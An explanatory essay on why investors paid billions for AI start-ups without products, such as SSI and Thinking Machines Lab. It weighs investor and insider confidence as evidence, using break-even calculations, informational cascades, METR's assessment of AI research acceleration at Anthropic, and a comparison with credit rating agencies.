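Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist. He had earlier helped create AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program that began the modern boom in neural networks. In November 2023 he took part in a brief, failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI (Hetzner, 2024).

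SSI planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI that can do everything people can without threatening them. Its lack of a product is therefore part of the plan, but it means investors don't get the early warnings that weak sales or unhappy customers would give them.

In September 2024, SSI raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. It had ten employees, according to ITPro's *OpenAI's former chief scientist just raised $1bn for a new firm* (2024). The investors included Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, two of the best-known American venture firms. Another investor, NFDG, was a fund that Gross helped run while he was SSI's chief executive, so its investment was not an independent endorsement of the company.

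In April 2025 SSI raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Greenoaks. Its valuation had risen more than sixfold in seven months, although it had published nothing. SSI had about 20 employees by then, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe Superintelligence Inc*, so it was valued at about $1.6 billion per employee.

Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI that June. SSI refused, and Gross left to join Meta's superintelligence lab. Sutskever took over as chief executive.

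In July 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, bought a stake in Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Nvidia said it had received "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research before investing (NVIDIA, 2026). If such access was rare, most earlier investors had probably seen little of the research. The chips in the deal will increase SSI's computing power tenfold, and Sutskever said the company now had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Neither side disclosed the amount, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) puts it at $5 billion, which brings SSI's total funding to about $8 billion.

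Nvidia's decision is the best public evidence in SSI's favour, because Nvidia has experts who can judge such research and they saw some of it. It is still hard for anyone else to rely on, because Nvidia didn't describe what they saw and also sells chips to SSI.

By August some of SSI's investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides owns shares in SSI, said it would launch a model within days. Globes also reported a theory from unnamed experts that the model could keep learning as it read, which today's models can't do.

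After more than two years, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had about 50 employees and had released no model, product or paper. FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 from 38% to 8%. It gives a 42% chance that SSI will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028. Sutskever has softened the original plan a little, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that even a direct route to superintelligence would involve gradual release.

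SSI's latest public valuation is still $32 billion. FutureSearch thinks there is a roughly even chance that this figure will be unchanged at the end of 2027, because SSI has shown that it can raise billions without publishing a price. An unchanged figure would therefore not be evidence that the company had kept its value.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with a group of former colleagues. That July, before it had released a product, the company raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz. Palazzolo's *The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati* described how investors and former OpenAI colleagues had flocked to her. When Meta offered several of her researchers large pay packages that summer, all of them declined.

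Their loyalty did not last. One co-founder left for Meta in the autumn, and in January 2026 several important employees returned to OpenAI within a week. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) called this a "cutthroat struggle for AI talent". By then three of the six co-founders had gone. The company was trying to raise money at a $50 billion valuation, and The Decoder reported that investors had grown uneasy. In April The Next Web (2026) counted nine members of the founding group who had gone to rivals: five to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to Elon Musk's xAI.

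Unlike SSI, Thinking Machines has released products that outsiders can test. Its first was Tinker, a tool that lets developers customise AI models, and its customers include the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. In July 2026 the company released its own model, Inkling, which anyone can download and modify. Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* that the company said Inkling was "not the strongest model available today, closed or open" and doesn't plan to make money from it. A second model, Inkling 2 Small, followed in November, according to 孙 (2026) in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿*.

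In September the company was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) traced the details to Andreessen Horowitz, which had described the talks to its own investors. The firm already owned shares, and their value on paper would roughly triple if the round went ahead at that price. Most outlets had repeated an early report of a $1 billion round and missed the correction.

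Mira Murati's startup was still preparing its funding round in November, and a third of its team had left, according to *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026). It was asking a price below the $50 billion it had sought a year earlier, even though it now had more to show. Investors may have valued it lower because of the departures, or because they tried Inkling and found it less impressive than they had hoped. Both prices come from talks, and nobody is known to have paid either.

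### Two newer companies

David Silver led research at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. He founded Ineffable Intelligence in London in November 2025. The company had no product in February 2026, when SiliconANGLE's *New AI startup Ineffable Intelligence reportedly raising $1B funding round* (2026) described its first talks with investors, at a valuation of about $4 billion. Two months later, Sequoia and Lightspeed led a $1.1 billion round at a valuation of $5.1 billion, the largest first round in European history, according to QOSHE's *Ex-DeepMind researcher raises $1.1B seed round for London AI startup Ineffable Intelligence* (2026). In June, the company arranged to use a large cluster of Nvidia's newest chips through Google's cloud business, according to BriefGlance's *London's New AI Titan Seeks Superintelligence on Google Cloud* (2026).

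Discovery Loop relied even more on its founders' credentials to raise money. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, announced the company in 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, who had also held senior positions at Google. They want to automate the cycle of proposing, running and learning from experiments, starting with AI research. Dean said their immediate tasks were to find an office and hire people. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures had already agreed to lead the first round, and Radical had seen the founders' slides only a few weeks before.

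According to The AI Corner, one slide listed people from the founders' Google teams who later founded companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and SSI. This is good evidence that the four founders can attract and train talented people, but weaker evidence that their method will work or that a small company will do it better than Google. Google's parent, Alphabet, also invested. It had employed the founders for many years, so it could judge them far better than an outside fund, although it may also have wanted to stay on good terms with them.

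By December Discovery Loop had raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 people, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*.

| Company | Founder credential | Money raised | Valuation | What investors could inspect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, former chief scientist of OpenAI | About $8 billion | $32 billion (April 2025) | Apparently little, though Nvidia saw some research in 2026 | No model, product or paper |
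| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, former technology chief of OpenAI | $2 billion, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia | $12 billion (July 2025), with talks at $40 billion or more | At first the team and its plans, later Tinker and Inkling | Two open models, one paid tool, new round last reported in preparation |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, former head of reinforcement learning at DeepMind | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion (April 2026) | Silver's earlier research and his plans | Has a computing deal, no reported product |
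| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean and three other senior Google researchers | $1.2 billion | Not public | Slides and the founders' earlier work | Hiring, no reported product |

### What the investors were paying for

Investors' public explanations are mostly about the founders. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that Sutskever had "pioneered fundamental breakthroughs", beginning with AlexNet, and that he was excited to see what SSI would discover. He didn't name anything SSI had already discovered, although secrecy could explain that. When Nvidia invested in Thinking Machines in March 2026, Huang praised its "world-class team" (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). In *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop*, Jordan Jacobs of Radical Ventures called Discovery Loop's founders "perhaps the most pedigreed AI founding team ever".

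Few people have led the training of an advanced AI model, so a company that employs several of them may be valuable before it has a product. But those researchers can leave, and a rival can hire them without paying the company's investors. Meta reportedly offered about $1 billion for Thinking Machines, and when its co-founder Mira Murati refused, Meta recruited members of the founding team one at a time.

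The prospect of a sale protects investors less than a company's valuation might suggest, but a sale far below the valuation can still return their money. SSI had raised $3 billion by April 2025. If its investors have the usual right to be repaid first (the terms are private), a sale at $3 billion, less than a tenth of its valuation, would have returned all their money. After Nvidia's investment, that would take a sale at about $8 billion. Meta's reported offer for Thinking Machines was half of the $2 billion the company raised in July 2025, so it would not have repaid investors in full.

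Suppliers of chips and computing power have another reason to invest. Globes thought SSI would probably spend Nvidia's investment on Nvidia's processors. Suppose a chip maker invests $5 billion in a start-up, which spends it all on chips that cost the maker $1.5 billion to produce. The maker has effectively paid $1.5 billion for shares priced at $5 billion, so it breaks even if they turn out to be worth 30% of that price. This advantage disappears if other customers would have bought the same chips at the same price. Nvidia also had to consider competition from Google. SSI had previously relied mainly on Google's chips, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), a summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting.

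Nvidia's deal with Safe Superintelligence (SSI) gives SSI scarce computing power, which makes it more likely to succeed and so benefits its other shareholders too. A pension fund that buys shares because Nvidia did gets that benefit, but unlike Nvidia, it can't offset the price of its shares by selling chips to SSI.

Investors could also have justified the price without any of these protections, simply because success would be worth so much. Suppose that an investor bought SSI shares at the $32 billion valuation and wants an average return of 20% a year for five years. The shares must then be worth 2.49 times as much on average, which corresponds to a company worth about $80 billion. If SSI will be worth either $1.25 trillion or nothing, the required chance of success is

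80 / 1,250 ≈ 6.4%

The $1.25 trillion is OpenAI's reported valuation in November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). SSI would have to sell many more shares to grow that large. If those sales halved the early investors' stake, the required chance would be about 13%.

Reasonable people could put Sutskever's chance of success at 13% or at 2%, and at 2% the shares were far too expensive. His record can't show which estimate is right, because there are too few scientists like him and none has yet built a superintelligence.

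### Three meanings of "unproven"

Less of the AI boom resembles SSI than the word "unproven" may suggest, because the word can refer to a company's technology, its product or its profits. Technology is unproven if nobody has shown that it works. A product is unproven if the technology works but it isn't clear that enough people will pay for it. Profits are unproven if people pay, but perhaps not enough to cover the costs and give investors a return.

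From the outside, SSI is unproven in all three ways. Silver and Dean have done outstanding research, but the systems their new companies hope to build are also unproven. Thinking Machines is further along. Anyone can check that Inkling works, and Bridgewater's use of Tinker shows that at least one demanding customer will pay. Neither comes close to showing that sales could support a $40 billion valuation.

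OpenAI and Anthropic have working technology and products that sell widely. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its revenue at more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $67 billion a year. Neither company has yet shown that it can earn enough to pay for all the computing power it has promised to buy. Anthropic was once closer to SSI's position, since it raised its first rounds in 2021 and 2022, before releasing its first Claude model to the public in 2023.

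Some doubt about the technology remains even when a company has large revenues, because shareholders may be paying for models that don't exist yet. At Anthropic's IPO, investors valued the company at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors who buy at that price need sales to keep growing quickly, which probably requires better models than today's.

PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association estimate that AI companies received roughly two-thirds of the money invested in American venture deals in 2025. Probably only a small part of this went to companies without products. SSI and Thinking Machines together raised $4 billion that year, a tenth of the $40 billion round that OpenAI announced in March. Most of the money at risk in AI therefore seems to depend on whether companies with many customers can become profitable enough, rather than on whether a famous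 scientist's secret research works.

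## What insiders' confidence and large investments show about unproven AI

Some investors paid billions of dollars for research that almost nobody outside the company had seen. People who build advanced AI know more about it than outsiders do, and they and their backers have staked careers and a great deal of money on it. The usual argument for trusting them is that people seldom take such risks on something they expect to fail, so their confidence is evidence that the technology will work.

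The first two steps are mostly right, although insiders gain when others believe them and much of the money belongs to someone else. The conclusion is weaker, because a person can sensibly invest in something they don't expect to succeed.

### The argument from serious money

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) argued that even a 1% chance of superintelligence within ten years would justify precautions. Two commenters debated the odds in January 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about doing the most good with limited resources, where Chappell had made the argument. An AI researcher called fergusq thought the chance was far lower than 1%. David Mathers, who works on AI forecasting, disagreed and cited the large investments in AI.

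Mathers argued that a company sends "a credible signal" that it will eventually succeed when the media watch it closely and it attracts serious investors, who pay only because they expect it to achieve some goal. He expected AI companies to lie to some degree, but thought they had a reason not to promise so much that nobody would ever believe them again. He also thought investors are harder to fool than the researchers a company wants to hire, because a researcher who falls for an exaggerated promise still gets a good job, while an investor loses money.

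In reply, fergusq said that OpenAI could go bankrupt if it didn't deliver, so its managers would say that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks) was close whatever they believed. If so, outsiders learn nothing from the statement.

That answers Mathers about companies' claims but not about the amounts investors pay. For investors, fergusq relied on personal experience. Those fergusq had met "don't understand the tech at all", and at investor events they would fund almost any company with qualified staff and business experience, regardless of its project. An acquaintance had sold a business for millions with no product, customers or research behind the idea. The one public example was Lovable, a Swedish start-up that investors valued at $6.6 billion although its coding tool ran on other companies' models. Lovable is a poor example here because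 its product worked and the doubt was about the price. The other stories are plausible but can't show how common such investors are.

Mathers agreed that AGI probably wouldn't arrive within ten years and argued only that the chance was too large to ignore. He added that he would feel "very differently" if the argument were about a 50% or even a 10% chance, because people often invest in things that probably won't work but would pay enormously if they did. He doubted that many people would invest for a 1 in 1,000 chance.

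### The chance an investor has to believe in

A general version of the earlier break-even calculation for SSI supports him on this. If a failed company returns nothing, an investor breaks even when

required chance of success = V × (1 + r)^T / (S × k)

V is the valuation at which the investor buys, r is the yearly return the investor wants, and T is the number of years. S is what the company will be worth if it succeeds, and k is the fraction of the original stake the investor keeps after the company sells more shares to others.

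Suppose an investor buys at SSI's valuation of $32 billion and wants a return of 25% a year for ten years. The company's expected value after ten years must then be 32 × 1.25^10, or about $298 billion. If success means a company worth $3 trillion and there is no dilution (k is 1), a 10% chance of success is enough, so the investor could buy even while believing the company has a 90% chance of failing.

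| Yearly return wanted | Success worth $1 trillion | Success worth $3 trillion | Success worth $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13% | 4.3% | 1.3% |
| 25% | 30% | 9.9% | 3.0% |
| 35% | 64% | 21% | 6.4% |

Dilution raises all of these figures. If the company sold a 15% stake in each of five more funding rounds, an early investor's stake would shrink to 44% of its original size, and the required chance in the middle of the table would rise from 10% to 22%.

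At the other extreme, an investor who wanted a 25% annual return and put the chance of success at 1 in 1,000 would need success to be worth $298 trillion, more than twice the world's annual output. So a large investment is fair evidence that somebody thinks the chance is more than negligible. It isn't evidence that anybody expects success, since the same $32 billion could reflect a belief in a 3% chance or a 30% chance.

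It is also hard to prove such an investor wrong afterwards. Yarrow Bouchard noted in the forum discussion that someone who gives AGI a 2% chance within a decade can still claim to have been right if it doesn't arrive. An investor who gave SSI a 10% chance could say the same if it failed. Only a long series of such bets would show whether 10% was a reasonable estimate, and few investors have made enough of them.

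The formula assumes that investors hold their shares until the technology succeeds or fails, but many plan to sell earlier. An investor who buys at a $32 billion valuation and wants a return of 25% a year for two years only needs to find someone willing to buy at $50 billion. Such an investor is betting on the opinions of later investors, who may be making the same bet. Mathers's argument doesn't cover these investors because it applied to people who invest only because they expect the company to achieve its goal.

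Fund managers can also profit from investments that lose money on average. Suppose a manager invests $100 million of other people's money with a 5% chance of getting back $1.2 billion. The average result is $60 million, a loss of 40%. But a manager who keeps a fifth of any profit receives $220 million if the investment succeeds, or $11 million on average, and owes nothing if it fails. In practice, losses on other investments reduce the manager's share, most managers invest some of their own money, and a bad record makes the next fund harder to raise. These limits help, but in a fund that lasts ten years, they can take a long time to affect the manager.

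Even careful investors spending their own money would tend to set the price too high, because the most optimistic one gets the deal. Suppose the true chance of success is 6%, and ten funds make honest estimates that are right on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will average 10.6%, enough to justify a price that requires a 10% chance of success. The same effect let banks profit from shopping among honest rating agencies. In a stock market, pessimists could push the price down by betting against the shares, but as fergusq pointed out, sceptics can do little about a private company's valuation except stay away.

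### Backers who follow one another

A long list of backers would be stronger evidence than a single backer if each had decided independently. But in 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people who watch each other can end up ignoring what they know themselves, which they called an informational cascade.

Suppose that 10% of companies like this one succeed, and that at the current price the shares are worth buying only if the chance of success is above 10%. Each investor studies the company privately and reaches the right verdict 60% of the time. Investors decide one after another, and each can see what the earlier ones did but not what they found.

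- The first investor gets a favourable result, which raises the chance to 14%, and buys.
- The second also gets a favourable result. Together with the first purchase it raises the chance to 20%, so the second investor buys too.
- The third gets an unfavourable result. This cancels one of the two favourable ones and brings the chance back to 14%. That is still above 10%, so the third investor buys anyway.

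The fourth investor can't tell whether the third one's research was favourable, because the third would have bought either way. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and buys too, as does everyone after that. When ten investors have bought, an outsider who understands this should put the chance of success at 20%. If all ten had done favourable research and decided independently, the chance would be 87%. If nine had copied the first without doing any research, it would be 14%, the same as if only the first had bought.

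The results can be bad even though every investor in the example acts sensibly. With these numbers and a long enough queue of investors, 31% of the companies that are going to fail end up with everybody buying, and the same share of those that would have succeeded end up with everybody refusing.

A rising price would interrupt the process, since the third investor might refuse to pay more after an unfavourable result. But investors in a venture round usually all pay the price that the lead investor negotiated. Bikhchandani and his co-authors also stressed that cascades break easily because they contain so little information. One piece of bad public news can make the next investors rely on their own research again. A company may therefore lose its appeal much faster than its many famous shareholders would suggest.

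It is less clear how often this happens in venture investing. In the AngelList experiment, the names of existing investors made no difference to the average investor's interest, so copying is far from universal. But investors spent less time with companies when more rivals were meeting those companies. Bouchard drew a comparison with forecasters, saying that if they all kept adjusting their forecasts toward the average, it would soon contain nobody's independent opinion. She also pointed out that the theory of efficient markets implies only that a person who disagrees with the market will seldom do better, not that the market's price is correct.

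### Insiders who sell and suppliers who buy

Many investors watch whether insiders keep or sell their shares, because that decision puts the insiders' own money at stake, while insiders can say anything in an interview with little risk.

In October 2025, according to Reuters, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. A pessimist could say that people who believed in AGI would have kept them. But an optimist with most of their wealth in one company should usually sell some. Suppose an employee thinks the shares have an even chance of tripling or becoming worthless, so that they will gain 50% on average. A standard rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible over the long run gives the share of wealth to keep in such a bet:

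p − (1 − p) / b = 0.5 − 0.5 / 2 = 25%

where p is the chance of success and b is the profit on each dollar if it comes. An employee whose entire wealth was in these shares would sell three-quarters of them while expecting a large gain.

Employees sold well under the limit of more than $10 billion that OpenAI had authorised. They may have held back because they were confident in the company, or because of taxes or rules on who could sell. The company's valuation has since risen to a reported $1.25 trillion, so the sales were not a sign that it was about to fall.

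Outsiders could learn more by comparing insiders with one another. If the people who see the research results sold most of their shares while the sales staff kept theirs, or if executives sold just before bad news, outsiders would have good reason to worry. Private companies don't have to publish such details, but officers and directors of companies listed in the US must report their trades. Anthropic is now listed, so anyone will be able to follow sales by its senior people. Even then, insiders who keep their shares may be wrong, like the securitisation managers who bought homes during the housing boom.

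People who resign from a start-up often give up shares they haven't earned yet, so the departures from Thinking Machines deserve more attention than its staff's earlier statements of loyalty. But Meta was offering huge sums, and someone can leave a promising company for a better offer.

Suppliers' investments are harder to interpret because suppliers, like Nvidia with SSI, may get part of their money back as sales. In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips. The chip maker described earlier effectively pays only 30% of the share price, so an investment that would otherwise need a 10% chance of success to be worthwhile needs only a 3% chance. An ordinary shareholder who bought at the same price would still need a 10% chance.

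Such deals can also lead other investors to count the same money twice, first as a sign of confidence in the customer and then, when the customer spends it, as demand for the supplier's chips. In the late 1990s, Lucent and other telephone equipment makers lent customers money to buy their products, then lost both the loans and future orders when many of those customers failed.

### How insiders' forecasts turned out

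If insiders' confidence is informative, their past forecasts should have been more accurate than outsiders'. Their record is mixed, and looks much better for recent predictions about AI's abilities than for broad promises with deadlines.

Geoffrey Hinton, then working at Google, said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists long after that. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, predicted AI smarter than the smartest human within two years, but it had not appeared by April 2026. Gavin Baker's forecast in August 2026 that SSI was days away from launching a model was also wrong.

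Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, correctly predicted that AI would write much more code, but he expected it too soon. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later this was false for the software industry as a whole. In October he said it was true of many teams at Anthropic, and by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would likely bring systems able to "figure out novel insights". They did so in mathematics, settling problems that people had worked on for decades.

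Many outsiders had expected slower progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, said only that AI might match people on months-long research projects "in under a decade" if trends held (*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, August 2025). In the forum debate, fergusq argued in January 2026 that AI systems were progressing slowly in the ways that mattered and that some of their test gains were "fluff". Later evidence counts against at least part of that argument. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability had sped up, apparently because of models trained to reason step by step. Customers were also spending more. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times early in 2026.

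The speed of AI research is perhaps the clearest case in which insiders knew more than outsiders. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a large effect either. Their surprise puzzled Mowshowitz, because people inside the AI companies had been saying for some time that progress was accelerating.

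Insiders' forecasting record is hard to score fairly, because people remember the boldest forecasts and nobody has kept a full list. Most of the successful forecasts also came from people at companies that were already training leading models and could see how the next ones were doing. Amodei's knowledge of Anthropic's unreleased models is little evidence of whether a different method will work at SSI or Ineffable Intelligence. An investor goes beyond the evidence if he trusts all AI insiders because some of them forecast the progress of large language models well. Spence's employer would make the same mistake if he used a signal of one ability to hire for another.

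### An outside look at Anthropic

Outsiders can seldom compare what insiders say with what they know, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an exception. A small team spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team examined test results for released and unreleased models, figures on staff and computing power, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

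The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure, an index that combines the results of many tests, had been growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

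Most of the evidence behind these conclusions is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of what the team had found most informative. It said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is believable, and METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether they affected important findings. But readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the evaluators, so for them the assessment is itself a credential-based signal. It is a fairly good one, because the evaluators saw the relevant data, charged no fee and reached a conclusion they hadn't expected. The main weakness is that they need AI companies' permission to do this work again. METR acknowledges that several of the companies have given it access and free use of their models.

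The assessment also allowed a check on Anthropic's own account. In August 2026 the company had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that a private version of the same report was less definite, with a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that describing the result as roughly 2 would have told readers more than describing it as less than 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought those models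 might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the rule in Anthropic's safety policy, which applies once the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is a plausible cause. That threshold gave Anthropic a reason to prefer a number below 2. There is no proof that this influenced the August wording, and 1.97 is less than 2. But fergusq had assumed that AI companies would always exaggerate, and Anthropic chose public wording that made its progress sound smaller than its private figures implied. An outsider who automatically discounted insiders' claims would have been further from the truth.

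In an earlier review of a similar report from February, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was very low but found the company's case for this inadequate. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". In a later survey, employees credited a new model with making them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned this result, asking what the survey question was and how long people had spent answering it.

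There are good reasons to distrust such surveys. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. The follow-up, however, probably underestimated the benefit of AI. Some programmers avoided submitting tasks on which AI would save them the most time, because they might have had to do those tasks without it (METR, 2026).

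By autumn, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting that the company's internal models sped up their work about 12 times. Cotra, who works at METR and had no part in the assessment, found this roughly consistent with the doubling in the overall pace of progress. To illustrate her reasoning with round numbers, suppose that half of past progress came from more computing power and half from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Better methods depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, researchers must work nine times as fast, the square of three. Cotra put the current figure at around 10, because each further improvement is harder to find. She called this very uncertain, and a different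 assumption about the value of experiments would change it a lot.

In November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders more than it had told the public in August. Zinner (2026) traces the change in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The share prospectus first said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, eight days before the company priced its shares, an amended version said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. A prospectus is a better source than an interview because shareholders can sue over false statements in it, but it is much harder to prove that an expectation was false than that a sales figure was.

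The METR assessment is good evidence that Anthropic's insiders knew something important before most outsiders did. It doesn't show that faster research will bring in enough money to pay for the company's computing commitments, because competitors may be speeding up too and customers may get most of the benefit through lower prices. Nobody appears to have published a comparable assessment of SSI.

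## Where the comparison between rating agencies and venture investors holds and fails

Someone who refuses to buy shares in a company like SSI because its famous backers like it can defend the refusal with an argument drawn from the rating agencies:

1. A trusted party vouches for something that others find hard to inspect.
2. That party gains by approving it, even if the approval turns out to be wrong.
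3. Others rely on the approval without checking for themselves.
4. Therefore the approval deserves little weight.

The three premises are also true of many people whose approval is worth having. A surgeon who recommends an operation gets paid for performing it, and most patients can't check the diagnosis, but a good surgeon's recommendation is still strong evidence that the patient needs the operation. The conclusion follows only if the gain leads the trusted party to approve many things it would otherwise reject.

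Suppose 10% of companies are good, and an honest judge approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. An approved company then has a 25% chance of being good. If a fee tempts the judge to approve half of the bad companies it would have rejected, that chance falls to 13%. If the fee tempts it to approve only a tenth of them, the chance is still 21%. The damage therefore depends on what restrains the judge, such as the risk of a large loss when it is wrong or the quick discovery of its mistakes.

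Premise 3 is different because other people's failure to check doesn't make the original approval less accurate. But when the people most likely to catch an error don't check, one mistake can spread to many buyers.

### Agencies, lead investors, founders and employees

All three premises fit the agencies that rated mortgage securities. Bond analysts "don't go out into the field" (Fortune, 2013), the sellers paid the agencies, and most buyers of AAA tranches didn't look any further. But the agencies gave riskier pools smaller AAA tranches, so their work contained some information. "Little weight" is therefore fair for the promise of safety implied by an AAA rating, but too harsh for the ratings as a whole.

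A lead investor buys shares rather than publishing an opinion, but other people treat the purchase as one. The lead investor can ask to see anything and walk away if the company refuses, although investors in popular rounds often check less. A rating agency earned its fee when the deal closed, whereas a lead investor gets only shares, which earn it nothing unless the company pays out profits or someone later buys them. The other investors in a round usually accept the lead investor's price, but the AngelList experiment suggests that many investors pay little attention to who else has bought.

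Founders know the most about a company and gain the most if others think well of it. Investors know this, and few take a founder's forecasts at face value, so premise 3 is mostly false. The argument also applies only to what founders say. A founder can't produce an earlier success just by wanting to raise money, so the value of a track record depends on how well it predicts future success, which it does modestly.

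Employees vouch for a company mainly by joining it and staying. A researcher sees experiments fail long before investors hear about them, but may know nothing about sales. If the company collapses, the researcher's shares become worthless and a few years of work are lost, but the researcher keeps the salary already earned. Former employees who have sold their shares are useful witnesses because they have worked inside the company and no longer profit from praising it, though some will have a grudge or a job with a rival.

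| Party | Access | Cost of error | Independence | Speed of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating agency before 2008 | A summary of the loans, without the loan files | Damage to its reputation, and legal settlements years later | Low, since the seller chose and paid it | Slow, and misleading while house prices rose |
| Lead investor | Whatever the company agrees to show | Part of a fund, mostly clients' money, and perhaps a smaller next fund | Fairly high before its first purchase, low afterwards | A new share price in a year or two, cash often much later |
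| Founder | Nearly complete | Years of work and often most of the founder's wealth | None | Weeks for an experiment, years for a business |
| Employee | Good for the employee's own work, patchy elsewhere | Some shares and a few years, but not the salary | Low while holding shares | Weeks for an experiment, years for the shares |

The table suggests that the comparison is weakest for lead investors on the cost of error, though how weak depends on whose money they lose.

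### How venture firms earn their money

Moody's had no money in the bonds it rated, while a venture firm buys shares in the companies it backs. But most of the money a venture firm invests usually belongs to its clients. *Fund Economics Report 2025* (Shad and Dowd, 2025), which used records from about 2,000 private funds, found that the managers of a typical venture fund supply 1.7% of its money, or 1.5% in funds larger than $250 million. If a large fund whose managers supplied 1.5% puts $50 million into a company that fails, the managers lose $750,000 of their own money.

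Their fees are much larger. Metrick and Yasuda (2007), in *The Economics of Private Equity Funds*, studied the terms of 94 venture funds and 144 buyout funds, which buy whole companies. The most common fee was 2% a year, normally charged at first on all the money clients had promised, including what the managers hadn't invested yet. Most funds reduced the fee after about five years. Over the life of the median venture fund, fees totaled 17.75% of the promised money. The managers also took a share of the profit, nearly always 20%. Most venture funds counted as profit only what came in after clients had recovered everything they put in, including the fees.

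In a $1 billion fund on these terms, managers who put in 1.5% of the money lose $7.5 million of their own if the fund's companies bring in only $500 million, but they still collect about $178 million in fees. If the companies bring in $3 billion, the managers collect the same fees plus $400 million of the profit. The fees have to cover salaries and offices, so they aren't all gain. Metrick and Yasuda estimated that about 60% of managers' expected revenue, across both kinds of fund, didn't depend on performance. The estimate in the published version of the paper (Metrick 2010) is about two-thirds.

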